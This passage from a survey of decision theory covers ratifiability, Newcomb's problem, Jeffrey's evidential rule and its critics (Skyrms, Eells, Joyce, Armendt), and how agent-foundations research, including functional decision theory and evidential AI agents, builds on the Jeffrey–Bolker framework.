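| Act 1 | 1 | 0 | −50 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −100 |

With the Nice Demon, both acts are ratifiable. If you suppose that you do act 1, it is worth 1 and act 2 is worth 0. If you suppose that you do act 2, it is worth 2 and act 1 is worth 0. Ratifiability therefore doesn't favour act 2, even though it is worth twice as much. *Back to ratificationism?* considers two ways to choose among ratifiable options: by expected utility, or by expected utility conditional on the option itself. In Skyrms's example, you start out 90% sure that the demon predicted act 1. Causal expected utility then favours act 1 (.9 to .2), while desirability favours act 2 (2 to 1). So the dispute that ratifiability was meant to settle recurs over which ratifiable act to choose.

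The conflict between desirability and causal expected utility also persists as you make up your mind, though some defenders of Jeffrey had hoped it would disappear. Since you are certain that the demon is right, the desirability of act 1 stays at 1 and that of act 2 stays at 2 throughout your deliberation. If you settle on act 1, its causal expected utility rises to 1 and that of act 2 falls to 0, but act 2 still has the higher desirability. Skyrms uses this case to prove that no coherent model of deliberation in which the probabilities of states given acts change continuously can always bring the two measures into agreement.

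In the Mean Demon case, no act is ratifiable. If you suppose you do act 1, you expect to lose 50 and would rather do act 2. If you suppose you do act 2, you expect to lose 100 and would rather do act 1. Jeffrey's original rule at least picks act 1, since −50 is better than −100. Tossing a coin could help if it carried no penalty and the demon couldn't foresee how it would land, but Skyrms thinks we are not entitled to assume either. He suggests that an agent who sees that no act is ratifiable may as well take the one with the highest current U and put up with the regret.

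### Correlated slips

An additional rule might settle cases where a theory gives no answer or a tie. But Jeffrey gave up on ratifiability as a general solution because it gives what he considered the wrong answer in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Lewis, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, describes the dilemma as two Newcomb problems side by side. Two prisoners in separate cells can each confess or stay silent. If both confess, each serves four years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten years. Confessing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does. But if they are so alike that each takes his own choice as a strong clue to the other's, silence has a desirability of about −1 and confession about −4.

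In Jeffrey's original treatment, once a prisoner has decided, whether he carries out his decision tells him nothing about the other. Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which whatever might make one prisoner depart from his decision would probably have the same effect on his twin. The desirabilities are then roughly as follows:

| Supposed decision | Act performed | Unrelated slips | Correlated slips |
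|---|---|---|---|
| Confess | Confess | −4 | −4 |
| Confess | Stay silent | −10 | −1 |
| Stay silent | Confess | 0 | −4 |
| Stay silent | Stay silent | −1 | −1 |

When the slips are unrelated, confessing looks better on either supposition, so it is the ratifiable choice. Correlated slips make silence the ratifiable choice instead, because it then looks better on either supposition. Yet neither prisoner can influence the other in either version, and Jeffrey was sure that confessing was still right. His test compares the desirability of the acts after the decision, so it works only if the decision accounts for all the evidence that the act provides, which it does not do when slips are correlated.

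According to Sobel, Jeffrey still believed in ratifiability in 1981 and changed his mind while finishing the 1983 edition. Its preface says that the new rule gives the right solution in many of the troublesome cases, but adds "(alas! not all)". Sobel doubts that van Fraassen's case is plausible, because a change of mind does not count as a slip and it is hard to see why a stroke, say, would hit both prisoners or neither. But he thinks it is enough that the case is possible. Skyrms's definition gives Jeffrey's preferred answer here, since it holds the other prisoner's act fixed when comparing confession with silence. Holding that act fixed depends on a prior judgment that one prisoner's act does not influence the other's.

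### Eells's defence from self-knowledge

Eells tried to show that the original rule needed no revision. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out his argument step by step. Suppose that a common cause C lies behind both your act A and the state of the world. If you are rational, C can affect your act only through your beliefs and desires. Let T be a full description of those beliefs and desires. Then

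P(A given T and C) = P(A given T and not-C).

If you know T, your act gives you no further evidence about C, and therefore none about the state. An act's desirability then equals its causal expected utility, and Jeffrey's rule favours taking both boxes. Philosophers call T a "metatickle", after an imagined tickle in the finger that would reveal whether the million is in the box.

Van Fraassen's case is a problem for this argument too. As Armendt notes, self-knowledge makes states independent of rational *choices*, and this independence extends to acts only if choices and acts are suitably linked. A prisoner may know his beliefs, desires and decision perfectly, but if the influences that might stop him from carrying out his decision would also stop his twin, his act is still evidence of what his twin does.

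David Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent who knows her own mind cannot face a Newcomb problem, but saw no reason to restrict decision theory to such agents. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) replies that it is fair to compare the best versions of two theories, and that causal decision theory also makes heavy demands on those who use it.

Sobel's Popcorn Problem shows that self-knowledge may not help even when it removes the correlation. You want popcorn but are nearly sure that the cinema has sold out. You also believe that a subliminal signal flashes on the screen only when there is popcorn, and that you will almost certainly go to the lobby if and only if the signal influences you. Going is therefore a near-certain sign of popcorn, and has the higher desirability. If you take this into account as you deliberate, you become more confident that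 you will go, and so more confident that there is popcorn. By the time your act no longer provides evidence, you have persuaded yourself to make a wasted trip. In Newcomb's problem, removing the correlation is enough because two-boxing is better in every state. Here neither act dominates, so it also matters which beliefs you end up with. Sobel adds that ratifiability fails in the same way, because going can be ratifiable while staying in your seat is not.

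Reflection may also remove the correlation between the agent's act and the prediction. Huttegger describes a model by Skyrms in which an agent facing the two boxes leans towards whichever act currently has the higher desirability, and the correlation fades as she approaches certainty about what she will do. She first leans towards taking one box, but as she grows surer of it, taking both begins to look better. She can get stuck where the two acts are equally desirable, nearly but not fully certain that she will take one box. Huttegger argues that she has no reason to stop thinking there, since her acts and the prediction are still correlated. If further reflection keeps reducing the correlation, she ends up taking both boxes.

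His model makes an exception for an agent who believes that the predictor knows more about how she decides than she can discover by reflection. The exception is large, because it is natural to believe this of a predictor with a 99% success rate. Khan extends the model to Death in Damascus, a problem in which each act makes the other look better, and finds that it does not reliably make the two theories agree.

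### Are Newcomb problems decisions?

Jeffrey took a different approach in *Decision*. He compared Newcomb problems to M. C. Escher's staircase, on which every step makes sense but climbing continuously brings you back to where you began. In his view, an agent who accepts all the stipulations of the problem cannot regard herself as making a choice.

He argued first that the problem supplies too many probabilities. If it fixes the probability of each prediction given each act and also that of each act given each prediction, it fixes the probabilities of the acts as well. With "empty" for an empty opaque box,

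P(both) / P(one) = [P(both given empty) × P(empty given one)] / [P(one given empty) × P(empty given both)].

Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of people who take both boxes and 99% of people who take only the opaque box, and that 90% of people whose opaque box is empty take both. The odds that you will take both are then (.9 × .01) / (.1 × .99), or 1 to 11. If these figures stay fixed, your probability of taking both boxes stays at 1/12, so you can never become certain that you will take them. But the usual statement of the problem gives only the predictor's accuracy for each act, which does not determine the probability of the act.

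Jeffrey held that in a genuine decision, the probabilities of states given acts stay constant during deliberation while the probabilities of the acts change. For the smoker who thinks smoking causes cancer, the probability of cancer given each act is the same however close he is to quitting. The desirabilities of his acts therefore stay constant too, and Jeffrey's original rule works.

The statistician R. A. Fisher took seriously another explanation of the link between smoking and cancer, on which a gene inclines people to both. Jeffrey gave a smoker who accepts this hypothesis the following probabilities:

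| | Bad form of the gene | Good form of the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that he has it | .3 | .7 |
| Chance that he continues | .9 | .5 |
| Chance of cancer | .2 | .01 |

Continuing raises his probability for the bad form from .3 to .27/.62, or about .44, and quitting lowers it to .03/.38, or about .08. His probability of cancer is .093 given that he continues and .025 given that he quits, the same as for the first smoker. With the same utilities, the expected utility of quitting is again higher by 1.8.

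These figures would change if he learned which form of the gene he had, because his chance of cancer would then be the same whether he continued or quit. Continuing would score higher than quitting by 5 − 4 × .2 = 4.2 if he had the bad form and by 5 − 4 × .01 = 4.96 if he had the good one. He would prefer to continue in either case, so quitting's initial advantage comes entirely from what it would indicate about his genes.

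Jeffrey said that this smoker would be foolish to quit, but he denied that the smoker has a decision to make. The smoker's probability of continuing is .62, and learning about his gene would move it to .9 or .5. He can't see himself as able to bring it close to 0 or 1, so neither continuing nor quitting is an option for him. He is trying to discover how his mind is already made up. Jeffrey thought this predicament was familiar to people who have "quit" many times.

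Jeffrey recognised that the description fits the boxes less well, because anyone can reach out and take one or both. He suggested treating the choice and the prediction as two draws from an urn that contains "one" and "two" tickets in an unknown proportion. If you consider every proportion equally likely, the probability that the predictor drew "two" is 2/3 if you did and 1/3 if you did not. As you become surer that nearly all the tickets are of one kind, this difference shrinks, and once it falls below .001, taking both boxes has the higher desirability. Taking one box would remain more desirable however sure you became only if the correlation were perfect, and Jeffrey found that very hard to accept as a real possibility.

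Jeffrey later changed his position again. In *Subjective Probability*, a review of Jeffrey's last book, Fitelson (2005) reports that the book's closing section renounces much of what Jeffrey had said about Newcomb's problem for many years.

### Joyce's reply and the current debate

Joyce answers that Jeffrey gave past correlations too much weight in determining an agent's beliefs about her own acts. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, trace Joyce's reply to the idea that beliefs about one's own decisions can be self-fulfilling. If becoming confident that you will take both boxes leads you to take them, your confidence is evidence that you will. While you deliberate, you may therefore set aside your earlier evidence about what you were likely to do. An onlooker might be right to use the odds of 1 to 11, but you need not. You can raise your probability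 of taking both boxes to 1 while the predictor's accuracy for each act stays at 99%. The probability of each act given each prediction changes instead, as it does in any ordinary decision. Joyce concludes that Newcomb problems are real decisions and real counterexamples to Jeffrey's rule.

Joyce limits this freedom to acts that the agent is currently deliberating about and that she thinks depend only on her decision. The choice between one box and two easily meets this condition. The smoker who has failed to quit several times may not meet it, so Jeffrey's view of him could still hold. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* objects to the basis of the reply, arguing that accounts like Joyce's rely on a flawed notion of justification and imply that people are free to choose beliefs that they in fact form in response to evidence. Liu and Price think that much of the dispute over whether agents can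 predict their own acts is about words. Frank Ramsey would have called the state Joyce describes an intention, and Joyce calls it partly a belief, but both hold that ordinary evidence does not settle it for the person deliberating.

Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or both. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents the problem as one in which causal and evidential agents reach different conclusions and neither correctly represents the causal structure of their situation. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, attributes 57 years without a consensus to a failure to consider concrete cases. He argues that someone could stage the problem with present-day technology by using statistical patterns in people's choices to predict them, because modestly accurate predictions are enough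 to make causal and evidential decision theory disagree. In these cases he recommends taking both boxes.

Neal's conditions bear on Jeffrey's claim that Newcomb's problem isn't a decision. Neal requires that nothing a participant notices while deliberating, including a leaning towards one box, should appreciably change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy given each act. Jeffrey required nearly the same constancy of a genuine decision. If people can face such a choice, it counts as a genuine decision by Jeffrey's own standard, and his original rule favours one box throughout the participant's deliberation.

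Neal argues, however, that if the predictor is nearly perfect, causal decision theory also recommends taking one box. He says such accuracy would require simulating the participant's thoughts, and that on a functionalist view of consciousness the simulated person would be conscious and unable to tell that she was not the real one. Since the participant might therefore be the simulation, her choice might determine whether the million goes into the box.

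## What causal decision theory and agent-foundations research keep from Jeffrey

*The Logic of Decision* contains two theories that one can accept or reject separately. The first describes an agent's state of mind. She assigns probabilities and desirabilities to a single system of propositions, which includes propositions about her own acts, and Jeffrey's formula connects the two. With Bolker's preference axioms added, this is the Jeffrey–Bolker framework. The second theory is evidential decision theory, the rule that she should choose the act with the highest desirability. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, point out that people often switch between the two theories when they speak of "Jeffrey–Bolker", and that the framework allows other rules, including causal ones. A two-boxer can therefore agree that desirability measures how good a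 piece of news is, but refuse to choose acts by it.

### A two-boxer's preferences and impartiality

Such a two-boxer has to be careful about which of her preferences the framework describes. Armendt reasoned that desirabilities reproduce the order of any ranking that satisfies Bolker's axioms. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box has the higher desirability, but the two-boxer prefers to take both, so her preferences for action must break one of the axioms. Armendt's example shows that they break impartiality, which requires the test for equal probability to give the same result with every test proposition.

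The example adds a small windfall to the problem. Let P be the proposition that you receive $1,000 tomorrow from out of the blue, say by finding money in the street. P is improbable, and it has no connection with your choice or with the prediction. Now compare two propositions:

- X: the predictor forecast one box, you take both, and there is no windfall.
- Y: the predictor forecast one box, you take one, and the windfall comes.

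You end up with $1,001,000 under both X and Y, so you are indifferent between them. Let C be "the predictor forecast both boxes", and let D be "the predictor forecast one box, you take one, and there is no windfall". C and D are both worse than X and Y and incompatible with them. Impartiality implies that if you are indifferent between "X or C" and "Y or C", you must also be indifferent between "X or D" and "Y or D".

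Armendt sees no reason to doubt the first indifference, but he doesn't prove it. It follows if we extend causal expected utility to these disjunctions and hold the probability of each forecast fixed. If m is your probability that the predictor forecast one box, "X or C" and "Y or C" are each worth m × 1,001,000 + (1 − m) × des(C).

The second indifference fails. "X or D" is equivalent to "the predictor forecast one box and there is no windfall", which gives you a million, plus a thousand if you take both boxes. "Y or D" is equivalent to "the predictor forecast one box and you take one", which gives you a million, plus a thousand if the windfall comes. If you are equally likely to take one box or both, the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the windfall has probability .001, then you have a .01 chance of taking both boxes given a forecast of one. So "X or D" is worth 1,000,010 and "Y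 or D" only 1,000,001. Armendt asks only that the windfall be much less probable than your taking both boxes. But on this calculation, you would be indifferent only if the windfall were exactly as probable as your taking both boxes *given* a forecast of one.

If you rank the same propositions by their value as news, you don't violate impartiality. X is about ten times as probable as Y, so "X or C" has a desirability of about 10,900 and "Y or C" one of about 2,000. You are no longer indifferent between these two, so impartiality doesn't constrain how you rank "X or D" against "Y or D".

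Armendt concludes that Jeffrey's theory is right about preferences for news and wrong about preferences for action. His example, though, depends on preferences for action between propositions like "X or C", which nobody can choose to make true. A causal decision theorist could reply that her rule ranks only acts, but that ranking isn't rich enough for Bolker's theorem, so she would need another foundation. Armendt hoped to build one in Jeffrey's style, because it would need no artificial lotteries, but had not yet done so.

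### One equation and two ways to suppose an act

Joyce, a causal decision theorist, thinks that causal decision theory cannot be stated properly without Jeffrey's equation. The simple formula for causal expected utility, like Savage's, works only if the states are chosen correctly. In Newcomb's problem, for example, it favours taking one box if the states are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". Joyce therefore wants a formula that is partition invariant, as Jeffrey's is.

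He starts from a point he credits to Jeffrey, that an agent should evaluate each act from a perspective that takes its performance into account. To do this she needs a supposition function, which is a rule for revising her probabilities on the supposition that some condition C is true. Joyce sets three requirements:

- The revised probabilities obey the laws of probability.
- P(C supposing C) = 1.
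- P(X supposing C) ≥ P(C and X), for every X.

The third means that supposing C never takes probability away from the ways in which C may already be true. The desirability of X on the supposition that C is then

des(X supposing C) = Σ [P(w and X supposing C) / P(X supposing C)] × des(w),

where the sum runs over the worlds w. This is Jeffrey's equation with revised probabilities in place of the agent's current ones. Joyce argues that any partition-invariant theory of conditional utility must have this form. A rational agent chooses an act A only if des(A supposing A) is at least as great as des(B supposing B) for every alternative B.

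Conditioning is one supposition function. It discards the worlds where C is false and scales up the rest in proportion. Imaging, which Joyce takes from David Lewis, discards the same worlds but moves the probability of each one to the world most like it in which C is true. For causal decision theory, the most similar world keeps everything that the act doesn't influence. In Newcomb's problem it therefore has the same amount of money in the opaque box. If you start out equally likely to take one box or both, the two methods work as follows:

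| World | Current probability | Conditioning on one box | Imaging on one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, million there | .495 | .99 | .5 |
| One box, opaque box empty | .005 | .01 | .5 |
| Both boxes, million there | .005 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, opaque box empty | .495 | 0 | 0 |

With conditioning, des(A supposing A) is des(A), which gives Jeffrey's original rule. With imaging, the states "right" and "wrong" no longer cause trouble. If you image on taking one box, the prediction has a .5 chance of being right, so one box is worth .5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000. If you image on taking both, the prediction again has a .5 chance of being right, so both boxes are worth .5 × 1,000 + .5 × 1,001,000 = 501,000.

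Joyce concludes that the choice of perspective is the "sole source" of disagreement between the two theories. Work from outside philosophy supports him on the form of the rules. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) writes both theories in the structural equations that statisticians use to model causes. Both agents maximize an expected utility, but the evidential agent conditions on the act, while the causal agent uses the utility that would result if an outside intervention fixed the act. Sjölander adds a separate variable for the agent's model of the world, because the rule applies to what she believes and her model may be wrong.

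However, Jeffrey and his critics argued almost entirely about this difference. Conditioning needs only the agent's probabilities, while imaging also needs a judgment about which worlds are most alike, and for a causal theorist that judgment depends on what causes what. Joyce believes that such causal beliefs cannot be reduced to conditional probabilities of propositions without causal content, though he says he gives no argument for this view. Jeffrey spent years attempting that reduction.

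The difference also affects how much of Bolker's theorem a causal theorist can use. Under conditioning, the values of all acts come from one probability function, so the acts fit into the single ranking that the theorem describes. Under imaging, each act's value comes from a different revised function. Preferences within each supposition can satisfy all the axioms, as Joyce requires, but a ranking assembled across suppositions may not, which fits Armendt's finding. Bolker's algebra is also atomless, so it contains no complete worlds. Conditioning does not need them, since it works with any partition, but Lewis's imaging moves probability from one world to another and so needs a substitute for them.

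### Agents that are part of the world they reason about

In agent foundations, the study of what an ideal reasoner and decision-maker would be like, the reason for preferring Jeffrey to Savage is that an agent is a physical system inside the world it has beliefs about. This reason has little to do with Newcomb's problem. Herrmann and colleagues, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, derive two requirements from the agent's being part of the world, and call the resulting view subjective naturalism. *Richness* requires a model to include every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including those about itself. *Austerity* requires the model to leave out whatever the agent thinks impossible.

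Savage's agent has probabilities only for states and has to rank acts that she knows to be impossible, so his theory fails both requirements. Jeffrey's agent meets them, and she can even have beliefs about what she will believe later.

In the discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, readers objected that Savage's theory can satisfy richness if we interpret "state", "act" and "consequence" broadly, since a state doesn't have to be external to the agent. That is true, but it makes the other problem worse. If states include what the agent chooses, some of the functions she has to rank assign consequences of choosing f to states in which she chooses g.

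Another objection concerned counterfactuals. We often learn by asking what would have happened if we had done something we know we did not do, and a strict form of austerity excludes such possibilities. The reply was that much of this reasoning is really about the future. Suppose you repeatedly choose between two rooms, one of which contains $100, and find you picked the wrong one. Thinking "I should have gone into the other room" may be a way of learning which room to try next time. This works for repeated choices, but, as was conceded in the reply, not every use of counterfactuals can be reconstructed this way. One reader gave the example of a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. An agent who has seen the contents can learn to do better in later rounds, but that does not help her in the first.

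A more technical worry was that events of probability zero can happen. If a physical constant could have any value in some range, each exact value has probability zero, though one of them is the true value. An atomless algebra avoids this by containing only propositions that place the constant within a range, never at an exact value. These ranges can be as narrow as we like and still have positive probability.

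The hardest case for richness involved the word "today". An agent wakes on seven mornings with no memory of the earlier ones, and each time picks one of two envelopes. The money's location depends on her previous choice. If she thinks the envelopes equally likely and always picks the first, she wins only on the first day. If she decides that the money is usually in the second and picks that, it is usually in the first. The reader concluded that "the money is in envelope 1 today" has no coherent probability and should not count as a proposition. The reply was that richness only requires us to include the beliefs an agent has, and that a precise account of "today" may still leave some cases without a stable belief. So richness does not determine which sentences express propositions, and Jeffrey's framework takes that as given.

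Herrmann and colleagues present Jeffrey's framework as a starting point. Herrmann thinks it needs more structure to represent how an agent comes to see herself as controlling something. Jeffrey distinguished acts from other propositions by the agent's power to make them true, but his algebra doesn't represent that power.

### Refining values and predicting oneself

Two papers from November 2025 show that Jeffrey's two theories can be separated, since one paper relies on the framework and the other on the rule. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni 2025) uses the framework to study when it is worth thinking further about what one wants. In its example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and at first any gain for one seems to be a loss for the other. Then they notice that "divide the orange" covers several possibilities. The arborist wants the seeds and the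 baker wants the rind, so a split that gives each the part they want is better for both than a generic one.

Jeffrey's framework suits this because an act is a proposition like any other, and in an atomless algebra one can always split it into more specific acts. London and Mohseni assume that an agent's current valuation of an act equals the value she expects it to have after reflection, and that she thinks reflection might reveal versions of the act that differ in value. Suppose that dividing the orange is worth 5 to her, and that she expects to discover two equally probable versions, worth 7 and 3. The average is still 5, but she will be able to choose the version worth 7. Whenever two versions differ in value, the better one is worth more than their weighted average, so reflection has positive expected value if it has no downside. If it does have one, she should continue only while the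 expected gain is at least as large as the loss.

The proof requires acts that the agent can subdivide, but it does not use the distinctive parts of Bolker's theorem. London and Mohseni suspect that similar results hold in Savage's framework, so Jeffrey's framework is convenient for this purpose but may not be necessary.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) adopts the evidential rule for artificial agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent divides her belief among hypotheses called universes. Each universe describes both the agent and her environment, which may contain other agents. Her actions are therefore evidence about which universe she is in.

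For example, suppose an agent gives equal probability to two universes. In one, she and another agent each cooperate with probability .9, and in the other, each does so with probability .1. If she conditions on her own cooperation, the probability of the first universe rises to .9, and the chance that the other agent cooperates is .9 × .9 + .1 × .1 = .82. If she conditions on her own defection, that chance is .18. Now suppose they play a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, so that she gets a million if the other agent cooperates and a thousand more if she defects. Cooperation has a desirability of 820,000 and defection one of 181,000. A causal version of the agent would learn about the universe from what she observes, but not from her own actions. She would put the other agent's chance of cooperating at .5 either way, so defection would be better by 1,000.

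Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for choosing the evidential rule. It lets agents cooperate in ways that causal decision theory rules out, and it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow for causal interventions. The first reason will not persuade a two-boxer, who already knows that pairs of evidential agents do better in such games but denies that this makes either agent's choice rational. The second reason concerns which kinds of agents are practical to build.

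They also face a limit that Jeffrey's framework makes explicit. An agent cannot condition on an act that has probability zero, so it could not evaluate an act it was certain never to do. They therefore assume "a grain of uncertainty", meaning that every possible history of actions and observations has positive probability. An agent can meet this condition by giving some weight to a universe in which everything happens at random.

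### Supposing a different output

Functional decision theory departs further from Jeffrey, because it changes what the agent supposes. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) treats an agent's decision procedure as a fixed mathematical function from beliefs and goals to actions. The agent asks which *output of this procedure* would lead to the best outcome, rather than which act would be the best news or have the best effects.

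The difference matters when something else computes the same function. Two working calculators will both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither influences the other. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a good predictor in Newcomb's problem is like the second calculator, since the prediction comes from an accurate model of the agent's procedure. When the agent supposes that her procedure outputs "one box", she also supposes that the model gave the same output, so she takes one box.

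So far functional decision theory agrees with Jeffrey's original rule, but the two differ on whether to smoke in a variant of Fisher's hypothesis. Yudkowsky and Soares replace Fisher's gene with a lesion that inclines the agent to smoke and also causes cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. She should refrain under Jeffrey's original rule, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. She should smoke under functional decision theory, because the lesion does not compute her decision procedure, so she assigns the same probability to cancer whichever output she supposes the procedure has.

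Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction with a point about commitments. A causal decision theorist would gladly bind herself before the prediction to take one box, because that would cause the million to be there, but she would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because that would not protect her from cancer. A two-boxer can accept this and reply that it gives her a reason to commit in advance, but no reason to pass up $1,000 once the boxes are filled.

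The definitions suggest that Jeffrey's framework, in its usual form, cannot express the new supposition. Suppose the agent's procedure outputs "both boxes". If that is a mathematical truth, then "the procedure outputs 'one box'" is as impossible as 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,337. A Boolean algebra has only one impossible proposition, and Jeffrey gives it no desirability. Joyce's more general equation does not help. His first requirement gives the impossible proposition probability 0 on any supposition, and his second gives whatever the agent supposes probability 1, so no supposition function can accept an impossible condition.

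One way out is to let the algebra treat mathematical claims as open until the agent settles them. "My procedure outputs 'one box'" would then have a positive probability and a desirability. But conditioning on it would not yield functional decision theory, since the output "smoke" may be just as good evidence of the lesion as smoking is. The agent would need a third supposition function, which changes the prediction along with the output but leaves the probability of the lesion unchanged. Such a function could satisfy Joyce's three requirements, and his equation would then give the values that Yudkowsky and Soares want. However, specifying the function requires saying which parts of the world compute the agent's procedure, just as imaging requires saying what her act can influence. Meulemans and colleagues leave functional decision theory aside partly because they find it hard to formalize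 in their setting.

Even this solution works only while the agent is unsure what she will decide. Once she is certain of her output, every alternative has probability zero, so Jeffrey's theory cannot rank it. His own rule has the same limit. Yudkowsky and Soares note that it recommends taking one box unless the agent is already certain that she will take both.
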